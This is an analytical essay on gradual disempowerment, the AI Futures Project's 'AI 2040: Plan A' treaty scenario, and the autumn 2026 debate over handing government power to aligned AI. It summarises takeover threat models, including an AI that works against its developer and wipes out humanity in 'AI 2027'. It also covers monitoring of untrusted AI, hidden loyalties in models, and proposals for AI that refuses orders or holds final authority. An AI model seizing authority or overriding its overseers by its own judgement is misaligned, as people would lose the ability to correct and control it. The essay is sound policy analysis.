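Some critics have asked for one plausible, step-by-step story in which no human ends up in charge of anything. They ask, for instance, what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to spend less on data centres and more on people. The request is fair, and describing feedback loops in general terms does not answer it. But the critics' own prediction is also worrying, because a world run by a handful of shareholders or officials would leave nearly everyone else without influence.

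The two predictions call for somewhat different preparation. If power is likely to concentrate in a few hands, the priority is to stop anyone from gaining a monopoly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends, for example, spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across several democracies. If everybody is likely to lose power, preventing a monopoly won't be enough, because the democracies would still compete with one another.

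### Can everyone's AI be aligned if nobody likes the result?

Some critics argue that if people end up powerless and unhappy when their AI could have prevented it, the AI was never aligned with them. On this view, gradual disempowerment is an alignment failure, so assuming that alignment succeeds already rules it out.

People could lose influence to an AI that does as it is told because their own wishes conflict. Someone may want to keep a comfortable routine now and also want to have influence in thirty years. If an AI faithfully serves the first wish, the person may regret it later. An AI that always prioritized the wishes people would hold on reflection might avoid this, but it would have to push its users toward views they do not yet hold, and they would have less control over it.

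A further problem arises when people's individual choices harm the group. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a community in which good decisions need both shared general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. When people make an effort to learn, they add to the shared knowledge. Accurate AI advice makes that effort less worthwhile, so people learn less and the shared knowledge shrinks. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI agents leave them worse off. There can also be a tipping point, since shared knowledge decays unless people keep renewing it.

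In the model, everyone gets good advice and is right to take it, yet the harm grows as the AI improves. So AI can serve each user well and still lead to a result that nobody wants. The model is less useful for predicting the effects of superintelligence, which could presumably add to general knowledge without depending on what people learn.

The critics are therefore right if "alignment" means complete alignment in Carlsmith's sense. But the paper grants something closer to each system doing what its own operator intends, and in that case people still have to solve the problems that arise between them. AI could help them reach an agreement only if they wanted one.

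### Where is the resistance?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the story includes only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out most of what societies do when they feel threatened. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, form movements, fight over it and sometimes reverse it, at different speeds in different countries. The paper's "social singularity" is a sharp break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI, possibly before the technology arrives. Similarly, customers who expect a bank to fail can start a run that makes it fail.

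This is a serious gap in the argument. Fear of losing jobs and control could lead to bans, strikes or a new kind of political party long before AI has replaced anyone's vote. But once AI does most of the work and policing, strikers and protesters have little leverage, so Jedlička's point gives more reason for hope about the early stages than the late ones.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) later modelled what happens when resistance is weak. It simulates governments whose AI systems direct attention to the most visible crisis. Offices that work on slow problems lose funding and then experts. Officials delegate more to AI because human judgement looks slow, which weakens their own judgement. In the simulation, after 15 to 20 years without safeguards, human capacity has fallen too low to recover. Measures such as a right to contest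 AI decisions delay this to 25 to 35 years but do not prevent it.

These dates are not a sound basis for planning, because no society has gone through anything like this and there is no record to check the simulation against. Nearly every link in Sahoo's chain also strengthens the next, which is the pattern Jedlička objects to. The model is more useful as an account of how an office could lose the ability to take back its own work while keeping its formal powers.

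### Measuring influence while people still have it

People could lose influence to AI without any single step looking alarming, so several researchers want to measure the loss. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. A decisive coalition is a group that can settle a matter if its members agree, and it is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

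Imagine a committee of five people that decides by majority. Any three of them form a minimal decisive coalition, and there are ten such groups. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI could reduce the members' influence:

- **People lose their seats.** If two members leave and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can decide.
- **AI gains seats.** If four AI systems join the original five people, a majority is five out of nine. There are now 126 minimal coalitions, and only one of them is entirely human. The people can overrule the AI systems only if they all agree, while the AI systems need just one person on their side.
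- **AI sets the agenda.** The same five people vote, but an AI chooses which three of fifty possible options they see. Counting seats would not reveal any change.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could consist of AI systems or, for example, three generals, so we need the measure of who belongs to the coalition to distinguish disempowerment by AI from an ordinary dictatorship.

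Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as elections, the military and critical infrastructure. But a person who approves every AI recommendation without reading it still counts as a participant. An office could check for this by deliberately inserting a few bad recommendations and seeing whether anyone stops them. This might reveal more than counting how often people overrule the AI, because a very reliable system would rarely need correcting.

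Sahoo would go further and deliberately accept waste. The constitution would protect the budgets of offices that work on long-term problems, and some important decisions would require human deliberation even if AI could decide better, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they never use it. Both measures slow a country down, and if rivals do not adopt them too, they create the kind of yearly disadvantage that ruins team B in the example above. They would therefore probably have to be part of an international agreement.

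None of this is a full solution, and *Gradual Disempowerment* stated that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan. After the July 2025 workshop, *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* described the best available plan as "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". Further workshops followed in San Diego that December and in Berkeley in May 2026. One theme of the Berkeley workshop was political economy, including how political systems could adapt once they no longer need people.

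Moon and Boudreaux's most practical suggestion is to test whether an organisation could go back to human decisions. For instance, a tax office could run without AI for one week a year. In the first few years it would probably manage, with some delays. If one year it couldn't, its managers would know which skills the office had lost, while some of the people who used to have them were still around to teach them.

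## A year-by-year plan to 2040 from the AI Futures Project

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far at a concrete plan. It is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040 and use the time to make it safe. Six authors wrote it for the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit directed by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Thomas Larsen had the final say on its content. The story is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, is subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of".

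### A happy ending with a small committee in charge

The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), was a forecast with two endings. In both, a leading American company automates AI research during 2027 and then finds signs that its newest system is working against it. In the race ending, the company continues development, and the AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the slowdown ending, a committee of company executives and government officials votes to slow development. Researchers rebuild the system in a form they understand better and go on to develop a superintelligence that answers to the committee.

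The slowdown ending meets the success assumption, but a small committee that nobody elected to run the world is in control. Things go well because its members happen to share the benefits, and little in the story would have stopped them from keeping everything. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, count this ending as an irreversible concentration of power. The ending also depends on luck. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz compares it to a "hail mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football, which the authors included to show that a good outcome was possible in theory.

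In the new story, a US president chooses between several plans in 2029. Plan C, in which the leading company gives up part of its lead to work on safety, turns out much like the old slowdown ending. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimated how each plan would go if someone tried it. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports these estimates along with the authors' odds that each plan actually happens:

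| Plan | Years from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 6 | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI programme | 2–3 | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 1.5 | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company uses up some of its lead | 1.1 | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
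| D: race | 1 | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The authors think Plan S, an indefinite halt, might be better than Plan A, but they worry that an agreement to halt would collapse within a decade or so.

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers, but they imply that most of Plan A's advantage over Plan C comes from keeping AI under control, and much less from using it better afterwards. Of the futures that avoid a takeover, half are great under Plan C (20 out of 40), compared with 58 percent under Plan A (42 out of 72). Even if the world adopts Plan A and no AI takes over, the numbers imply about a two in five chance that the future falls short of great.

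### Testing a policy by writing out what would happen

The AI Futures Project believes that most AI policy proposals prove unworkable once someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. It calls this test "scenario scrutiny", which Kokotajlo discussed in an interview with Lawfare. The writer assumes that a government adopts the policy, then works out who does what next, in which year and with what equipment. If a rival's likely reaction would wreck the policy, the writer has to change it or accept the damage.

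Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives a good example of a problem that someone writing a two-page policy paper would probably have missed. (Alexander wrote some of the plan's text but is not one of its named authors.) Suppose the treaty slows AI research but doesn't limit economic growth. If the American economy then grows by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, America gains on China by a factor of (2.5 ÷ 2)^10, or about nine, in ten years. It could then crush China without breaking the treaty. The plan therefore also limits growth, and confines the fastest-growing industries to special zones that all parties monitor.

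Writing a policy out like this can expose contradictions, but it can't show that the policy will work. Detail tends to make any story feel more likely than it is. The comparison between plans is also lopsided, because Plan A has 90 pages and more than a dozen supplements while the others get short sketches. In *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project asks other people to write out the rival plans in the same depth.

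The authors do not let everyone in the story behave well:

- The US government makes only good choices, because the authors assume it does.
- China and other countries pursue their own interests and cheat when it pays.
- AI companies would strongly oppose the plan, the authors expect, but the wise government prevails over them and the story says little about how.
- AI systems may be misaligned, and nobody trusts them at first.

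Amodei, like MacAskill and Moorhouse, assumes that AI is aligned and asks what people will do with it. Plan A instead assumes that one government is wise, and predicts that this will probably lead to aligned AI. The government has to stay wise from 2029 to 2040, through the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, complained that readers can't easily tell which parts of the story are goals and which are there for realism. Larsen answered by pointing to a supplement that separates the two.

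### From the first inspections to superintelligence

After an election dominated by AI, the new US president proposes in 2029 that the US and China stop racing. China agrees, partly because it is losing. Neither side trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if each expects the other to cheat. Large owners of AI chips declare what they have, and inspectors from each country visit the other's data centres. All training of new models stops until there is equipment to monitor it, though people can keep using existing ones.

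Research resumes in 2030 under four principles. The parties slow down whenever they need more time to be confident of safety. They make nearly all AI research public, but not the trained models or people's private conversations with them. They let companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. They keep progress reversible by relying on bigger data centres instead of cleverer software, because a government can switch off a data centre but cannot erase knowledge of how to write better software.

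Publishing the research helps Chinese and American cheats as well as honest scientists. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the supplements, estimates that about 67 percent of progress in algorithms would leak to secret projects, compared with 14 percent if researchers had to live and work in sealed sites. The supplement accepts the leaks because it treats bad regulation as a bigger concern than secret projects. If the evidence is public, officials don't have to rely on the companies they regulate to tell them what it means. Publication would also make it harder for a company to give its AI a hidden loyalty.

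In the plan, AI reaches the level of top human experts in every field by 2035, and the parties hold it there for about five years. Researchers keep these systems in guarded data centres and monitor them until there is good reason to trust them. Meanwhile, enormous numbers of AI researchers work on alignment, and by 2040 people trust AI enough to let it become more capable.

The AI Futures Project doesn't want a much longer delay, because treaties expire. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before lapsing in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, as Alexander notes. A longer delay would also give secret projects more time to catch up, and better technology would eventually let someone train dangerous AI on hardware small enough to hide.

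### Checking the numbers

Some of the most widely repeated figures come from Alexander's introduction and differ from those in the plan:

| | Alexander | The plan |
|---|---|---|
| Existing AI chips located | 98.5% | About 99% |
| First citizen's dividend | $25,000 in 2033 | $45,000 in 2032 |
| Dividend in 2035 | $1.6 million | About $1 million |
| Dividend in 2040 | Not given | $10 million |

The difference over chips is small. A supplement quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that China, with a year's preparation, could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power. Alexander's figure is close to the pessimistic end of that range. The middle estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. By 2034, when the world has the equivalent of 60 billion H100s, that would be one part in 40,000. This is the main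 reason given for building so many data centres during a slowdown.

The dividend is a yearly income for every American adult, funded by fees on permits to run AI chips and robots. Alexander's amounts may come from a different version of the plan, since its authors have revised it repeatedly. Hamamoto also printed those amounts at first, then corrected them. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports the same amounts as the current plan.

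A dividend of $1 million a year for each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would cost $270 trillion a year, about nine times the country's present output. According to Hamamoto, the economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032. If it then doubled in each of the next three years, the fastest growth the treaty allows, by the end of 2035 it would be twelve times as large as at the start of 2032. The dividend would take three quarters of total output, or less if growth had already been fast before 2032. This is possible in principle, since the authors expect AI and robots to do 85 percent of all work by then, but the fees would have to collect most of what AI earns. The amounts are in 2025 dollars, and they would buy far more of whatever robots can make than of land.

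Adults outside America and China would get much less. The US would pay them an average of $1,200 a year at first and about $9,000 by 2035, when an American would receive more than a hundred times as much. The AI Futures Project describes this as a concession to political reality and doesn't think it is fair. The call-centre worker in Manila would still get more under this plan than from OpenAI's proposed fund.

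Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037, while Hamamoto reads the October version as giving an employment rate of 17 percent in 2038. Either way, most people live on the dividend. Kokotajlo expects them to be very comfortable, but finds the social effects hard to predict and thinks the change could be "bewildering and scary".

Many economists would reject the plan's growth figures. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubts that 50 percent growth in a year is realistic, and notes that even 50 percent over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. The AI Futures Project thinks world output would grow about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70 percent a year. If that estimate is too high, the case for inspecting data centres hardly changes, as the journalist Shakeel Hashim argued. But the dividend would be far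 smaller, and so would the surplus that gives both governments a reason to keep the deal.

### Nuclear weapons for AI, ordinary politics for people

Around 2040, the governments in the story split their powers into two layers. Aligned AI takes over what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer, which is the final say over things that could destroy a country or the treaty, such as nuclear missiles. People keep the policy layer, which covers day-to-day government. If a president attempted a coup or ordered a nuclear strike for no reason, the AI would refuse to go along with it.

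The reasoning is that once AI is fully aligned, the main remaining dangers come from people. A leader might break the treaty, start a war or seize power, and an AI that controls the weapons can prevent it. Whether people should ever give AI such authority is a larger dispute, but even if they should, nobody has a clear line between the layers. If a president sends troops to a rebellious state, this may be lawful policy or the first step of a coup. Somebody has to decide which, and if the AI does, it also has some power over policy.

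The handover goes well beyond missiles. By Hamamoto's account, people hand over so many institutions and so much equipment that they could no longer shut everything down. They would then keep the policy layer only because the AI respected the arrangement. In Carlsmith's terms this would still not be a loss of control, but people could not reverse it, so the outcome depends on the alignment actually being complete.

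The authors would prefer a slower handover than the one in the story. Alexander explains that superintelligence follows soon after the handover mainly for the sake of the narrative. If the AIs of 2040 asked for time until 2100 to be sure of the next step, Alexander would give it to them.

### Who gets the galaxies

The AI Futures Project put the allocation of space in an epilogue and a supplement because it feared that officials in Washington would stop taking it seriously if they read about auctions for galaxies. In the plan, superintelligence first works out what it can about the options, then helps governments divide up the universe. People would hold permanent property rights over distant resources and could sell them to one another. To enforce these rights, the supplement suggests a requirement on every probe sent to settle other stars. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*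 develops this idea.

*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that today's distribution of wealth would last forever under the plan. People who were rich before AGI could buy up other people's galaxies, and everyone else's descendants would belong to a permanent underclass, though a rich one by present standards. The essay's author would otherwise be delighted with the future the plan describes.

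The plan is right to leave this until after superintelligence arrives. But making the rights both permanent and saleable locks in a choice that nobody needs to make now. Expiring leases, or a ban on sales for the first few centuries, would leave more room to reconsider.

### What if the deal collapses?

In a discussion of the plan, one of its authors estimated about a 50 percent chance that the agreement breaks down or badly weakens before 2040, but only about a 10 percent chance that a secret project develops AI at the level of top experts without being detected.

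Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, argues that if the agreement collapsed, the result would be worse than if nobody had signed it. During the slowdown, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The authors estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030 would last about two weeks in 2033 (365 ÷ 25 days) and 14 hours in 2040 (365 ÷ 625 days).

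The plan's solution is called mutually assured compute destruction. America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its new ones in Canada, where the other country's forces can easily reach them. If either side breaks the agreement, both lose their new data centres and return to roughly where they started.

Davidson doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. If America cheated, China would have to choose between joining the race and destroying both countries' new data centres. The destruction would have to include factories and robots, or America could quickly rebuild, so it would ruin most of the physical economy. It would also leave China weaker relative to America. Both countries keep their older chips in storage, but China has far fewer, so its computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth.

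Davidson leans towards starting with the opposite approach, in which the parties stop building chips and let software improve slowly. If that turned out to be unsafe, they could still build more data centres later, whereas governments would be very reluctant to demolish existing ones. Software leaks more easily, and the AI it produces may be harder to understand, so Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer overall. But with a 50 percent chance of collapse, it makes sense to start with the approach that does less damage if it fails.

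### Would either government sign?

Davidson's figures also show how much each side would have to concede. At the start, America has 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and China has 8 percent. By 2040, the agreed shares are 35 percent for America, 20 percent for China and 45 percent for everyone else. Since the total grows about 10,000-fold, America ends up with thousands of times more computing power than it had, but a much smaller lead. Mowshowitz quotes commentators who doubt that China would sign a deal that keeps it behind, or that America would sign one that lets China catch up.

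Mowshowitz replies that peace agreements often look impossible until someone signs them, and that few people in January 2020 would have predicted lockdowns and trillions of dollars in emergency payments. These examples show that politics can change quickly in a crisis, but not that it would change in this direction. A frightened government might just as easily sabotage its rival.

Even a signed agreement might not settle much. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan explains in detail how each side can monitor and punish the other, but hardly explains how they would make decisions together. If Chinese regulators thought a new algorithm was safe and American regulators did not, publishing all the research would give them better evidence to argue over, but no way to decide whose view prevails.

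The AI Futures Project doesn't claim that governments are likely to adopt its plan. Rodriguez and Cox report that it puts the chance at 5 to 20 percent, a little above Hamamoto's estimate. Kokotajlo told them that even if governments adopted the plan, it would carry roughly a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe, which he compared to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

### A government that takes over the companies

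A reader of the announcement thought the plan had missed an obvious possibility. If AI becomes the main issue of the 2028 election and voters dislike the AI companies, a candidate could promise to nationalize them. The reader thinks American law already allows this, and doubts that any government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands.

In Plan B, the president does merge the major laboratories into a single project, but to defeat China. The AI Futures Project leaves out a scenario in which the government takes over the companies and also signs the treaty. That might make inspections easier, because one owner would answer for every American data centre. But it would put all of the country's most capable AI under one president, which is close to the problem with the committee in *AI 2027*. The scenario would probably need some protection against this, such as giving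 Congress or the courts their own access to the AI, and including it would improve the story.

### Dismantling chip production

Some readers asked why governments with enough political will for Plan A would not destroy the chip supply chain instead. Very few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that print them. If governments dismantled the factories and destroyed many of the existing chips, watching for attempts to rebuild might be easier than policing ideas.

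One author conceded that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about secret projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips hardly matters when the world has billions, but it could make up one of the most powerful computers left if nearly all chips had been destroyed. Its owners might then reach superintelligence first if they kept improving their software while negotiations dragged on into the 2040s.

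The reply is partly convincing, but it depends on the hidden project surviving for many years without new chips or spare parts. The negotiators would also lose the help of expert-level AI, which Plan A relies on to solve alignment. A halt therefore suits people who think such help would be dangerous or useless. Others in the discussion hope to use the time to make people more intelligent, but the author thinks raising everyone's intelligence substantially would take well over 30 years.

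### If AI progress stalls

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* praises the plan but calls for more discussion of what happens if AI improves more slowly than the plan's authors expect. A stall would weaken the plan because they want to finish before the treaty expires. If AI took until 2060 to reach the level of top experts, the treaty would probably have expired before it was needed.

A long stall doesn't look likely at present. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. Still, some parts of the plan would cost little if they proved unnecessary. The equipment for checking data centres would cost less than $10 billion at first and add at most about 1 percent to the price of each new centre. The dividend adjusts by itself, because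 permit fees stay low if AI earns little. Pausing all training and moving new data centres within reach of a rival's army would be very expensive if they proved unnecessary, so governments should make those steps conditional on a trigger of the kind MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend.

### What to keep if nobody signs

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and invite China to match it later. Chinese developers learn much from American models and published methods, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. By Lifland's estimates, moving from a race to domestic regulation raises the chance of a great future by 15 percentage points, almost half of the 32 points that Plan A would add.

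The simplest domestic measure is to limit how much computing power a company may use for AI research. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that leading companies use about half of theirs this way, and recommended a limit of around 10 percent. This fivefold cut would make an intelligence explosion last about three times as long, by the plan's rule that ten times the computing power makes one five times faster. The companies could use the rest to serve customers, which would also help spread AI beyond the firms that make it.

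Publishing all research would make less sense if China didn't agree to do the same, since America would be giving away its methods and getting nothing in return. Companies could still show their methods to the government and independent auditors. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes several similar measures, such as more transparency about automated AI research and more expertise inside government, chosen partly because they would have few downsides even if automated research never took off.

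It also recommends developing the technology for verifying agreements. Alexander estimates that the monitoring equipment for data centres would take one or two years to get ready, which is longer than it takes to go from automated coding to superintelligence in the AI Futures Project's version of the race. If engineers start only when two governments are frightened enough to want a treaty, the equipment might not be ready in time.

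## Whether aligned AI should be given power to govern

In Plan A, AI takes over the final say on nuclear weapons around 2040 and people keep everyday politics. In autumn 2026, AI company leaders, researchers and bloggers argued in public about whether AI should ever have such authority. The reason to keep a treacherous AI out of government is obvious, but it is less obvious why people should keep governing if an AI is aligned and governs better than they do.

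Handover means deliberately giving AI systems final authority over some or all government decisions, unlike the slow, unchosen loss of influence that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. Scott Alexander, who defended handover on the blog Astral Codex Ten in October 2026, also distinguishes it from "successionism", the belief that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at the cost of human lives or interests. Supporters of handover put human interests first and think that aligned AI in positions of control might serve those interests well. Alexander finds this plausible and complains that some critics conflate the two views.

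### Obedient soldiers and coups

The case for handover starts from the danger that human officials could use AI to become tyrants. Alexander argues that officials who secretly want to be tyrants can't get away with it today because they need workers and soldiers, who believe in democracy and can refuse to help. AI could replace both groups. MacAskill and Moorhouse had given a similar warning in 2025. Better alignment doesn't help if it only means that the AI does what its user intends, since a president planning a coup would want that too.

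Alexander doubts that most ways of dividing up control of the AI would stop a few people from taking power. If everyone owned an equal share of the AI that runs the economy, whoever commanded the army could still seize everyone's shares. If the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff all had to approve each order, they could agree to rule together. Every military order could require approval from a majority of voters, given with private digital keys, but Alexander doesn't expect anyone to set that up.

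Alexander may be too quick to dismiss shared approval. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) that the United States has thrived for 250 years because of checks and balances, not because its presidents were saints or geniuses. He wants no single party, including the AI, to have a monopoly on intelligence. A plot that needs the president, the courts, the opposition and fifty governors is much less likely than one that needs three people. But a court can restrain a president only if the people with guns follow its rulings. If the soldiers are AI systems that obey the president whatever the judges decide, no one will enforce the other checks. So even Barak's arrangement seems to need AI soldiers that can refuse an order.

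### From refusing orders to running the country

The first and weakest of Alexander's proposals, "Kemalist AI", would make AI soldiers loyal to democracy instead of to any person or group. Alexander counts this as a handover of power, because the government would ultimately rest on AI systems that believe in democracy. This would resemble today's reliance on human soldiers who believe in democracy, "just more final".

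The name presumably refers to the Turkish officers who saw themselves as guardians of Kemal Atatürk's republic. Turkey's army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. An AI army loyal to democracy could do the same, because it would have to decide what democracy requires and might conclude that the president must be removed. The danger is smaller if the AI is allowed only to refuse orders, because soldiers who refuse to fire on parliament leave the elected government in power. Mistaken refusals could still do great harm, for example if the army declined to resist an invasion.

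Alexander also considers a stronger arrangement, "President Claude", in which an aligned AI governs. If honest AI systems guarded the constitution, but politicians won elections with AI propaganda and then gave most of the future's wealth to their friends, people would be tempted to let the honest AI rule. The smallest change would be a constitutional amendment that lets an AI run for president. Alexander imagines a 2028 race between JD Vance, Marco Rubio, Gavin Newsom, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and a perfectly aligned Claude 10. Claude 10 can't lie, wants only to serve, knows when to defer to the public, and is closer to the reader's politics than the other four. He asks whether the reader would vote for it. Alexander sees the state as a service provider, and he sees no reason to exempt presidents from automation when people will automate rubbish collection if robots do it better.

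Alexander asks readers not to avoid the question by supposing that Claude 10 is secretly evil. That is fair in a test of principle, and anyone who assumes success asks the same. But the voters in the story can't assume success. They have test results, the word of the company that built Claude 10, and the campaign of an exceptionally charismatic machine. A clever fake would give the same speeches as an aligned candidate. A reader can therefore believe that people would be better off under Claude 10 and still think the voters should reject it.

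In Alexander's "Parliament of Angels", every citizen has an AI representative that learns their politics from essays, a questionnaire or a favourite pundit. It negotiates with the other representatives and votes as its owner would if they had more intelligence, knowledge and time. The owner can always override it. Alexander offers this as a way to avoid both corrupt politicians and direct votes on laws that nobody has time to read. He imagines a ballot measure called the End Homelessness Act, which gives one cent to ending homelessness and $10 billion to the interest group behind it.

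This arrangement at least keeps people's own opinions as the source of every law. Amodei supports something similar, using AI to collect citizens' opinions and look for compromises. The main difference is that in Alexander's parliament the AI votes even when a citizen does nothing. If most citizens used representatives built on the same model, one hidden loyalty in it could swing all their votes at once, so citizens would be safer if the representatives came from several rival developers.

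### What the company leaders say

The people who run AI companies say they oppose handover, though some seem to suspect one another of wanting it. In early November, Altman wrote that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and objected to a world in which they do whatever AI considers worth rewarding (The Tribune, *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*). Amodei speculates about a similar arrangement in *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which AI systems might one day give people resources based on what the systems think makes sense to reward. In July, Barak had compared Amodei's idea to a benevolent dictatorship. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (TheWrap, *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*).

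Three days later Axios reported that rival executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reports his reply that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Autocrats have claimed for millennia to govern better than messy democracies, he wrote. He doubts the claim, but thinks nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency even if it is true. He thinks this argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. He sees letting AI do whole tasks, such as designing a cancer drug, as a separate matter and often a good idea.

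Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026) reports Amodei's denial alongside his earlier remarks. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would give orders to people, and in February 2026 he told The New York Times that in "vital" cases people really want to hand over to AI. Neither remark shows that he wants AI to govern, since he may not want what he predicted, and the "vital" cases could be medical.

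Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, thinks many AI builders believe, but seldom say, that humans will inevitably lose their place as the main actors on Earth. Some builders welcome this, and others dislike it but can't imagine a plausible alternative. Ball rejects the belief in Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a lecture in October. The alignment researcher Jan Leike both denies and disavows the supposed consensus, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi.

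### Good government without self-government

Amodei's comparison with autocracy is a stronger argument against an AI that seizes power, or one that a company installs, than against Claude 10, which wins a free election and would start with as much legitimacy as any other winner. Voters already accept decisions by unelected judges and central bankers, partly because a legislature can change what those officials are allowed to do. An elected AI would lose its legitimacy if voters could no longer dismiss it, or if it were so persuasive that they never would.

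Ball's objection applies even to an AI that people could vote out. Citizens don't lose their standing because a neighbour has better judgment, and he sees no reason a more intelligent machine should change that. People built their civilisation and have lives that can go better or worse in it, so he thinks they have a right and a duty to take part in running it. Some critics reply that humans have never controlled the world. Ball agrees that nobody directs it from the top, but points out that no other species seriously competes with people for its resources.

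Someone who shares Alexander's view of the state may not find this convincing. A single vote almost never decides an election, so most people would give up very little influence and might get a government that ended poverty sooner. Alexander thinks bad politicians already cost many lives, and that fifty more years of decline at the recent rate would probably end in dictatorship, civil war or "some form of annihilation". Amodei's rule that nobody should ever trade self-determination for efficiency is hard to accept if millions of lives depend on making that trade. It is easier to accept if AI can advise while people decide, which would bring much of the benefit as long as leaders listened.

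Ball's standard also fails to rule out a dictator with an army of obedient robots, who would preserve human primacy because a human would still be in charge. Ball cares about individual rights and would presumably hate this outcome. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that in September Altman named two ways AI progress could go very badly: people could lose control of the future to AI, or power could concentrate in one person or company. A measure against one can make the other worse. Strict obedience in military AI, for instance, guards against a takeover by machines but makes a human coup easier.

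### Taking power back

People may not be able to undo a broad handover, which is the most obvious argument against it. But a coup could be just as permanent, and Alexander points out that the defenders of freedom have to stop every attempt.

A rough calculation can compare the two dangers. Let *q* be the chance each year that a small group seizes power for good, and *r* the chance that an AI which people have decided to trust does not deserve it. If people wait *t* years and then hand over, their chance of avoiding both disasters is

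(1 − *q*)^*t* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose *r* is 20 percent today, but would fall to 5 percent after twenty years of research into checking AI systems:

| | Coup risk 0.5% a year | Coup risk 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over now | 80% | 80% |
| Wait 20 years | 86% | 63% |

These numbers are all invented. The formula gives self-government no value of its own and assumes that a successful handover ends the risk of coups. Even so, it shows that the case for waiting depends on keeping the coup risk low in the meantime. AI soldiers that refuse to join a coup would lower that risk, though they would have to be trustworthy. This makes the weakest of Alexander's arrangements look more useful than the stronger ones, because it gives people more time to decide whether they want the others.

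### Whether human control would last

Ball and *Gradual Disempowerment* both warn that competition gives companies a strong incentive to remove people from decision-making, a pressure that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) had already described in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Barak replies that an economy is ultimately about what humans value, and that legislators can choose to trade some efficiency for autonomy. This is a reasonable answer for companies in one country, since a law can bind all of them, but it is weaker for armies because a country's laws don't bind its enemies.

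Human control can also become a formality. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes how military AI can shorten the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to minutes or seconds, which leaves little time to object. People also tend to trust machines even when warned not to. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30 percent of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. Someone who approves decisions under such conditions may mainly be there to take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this role a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

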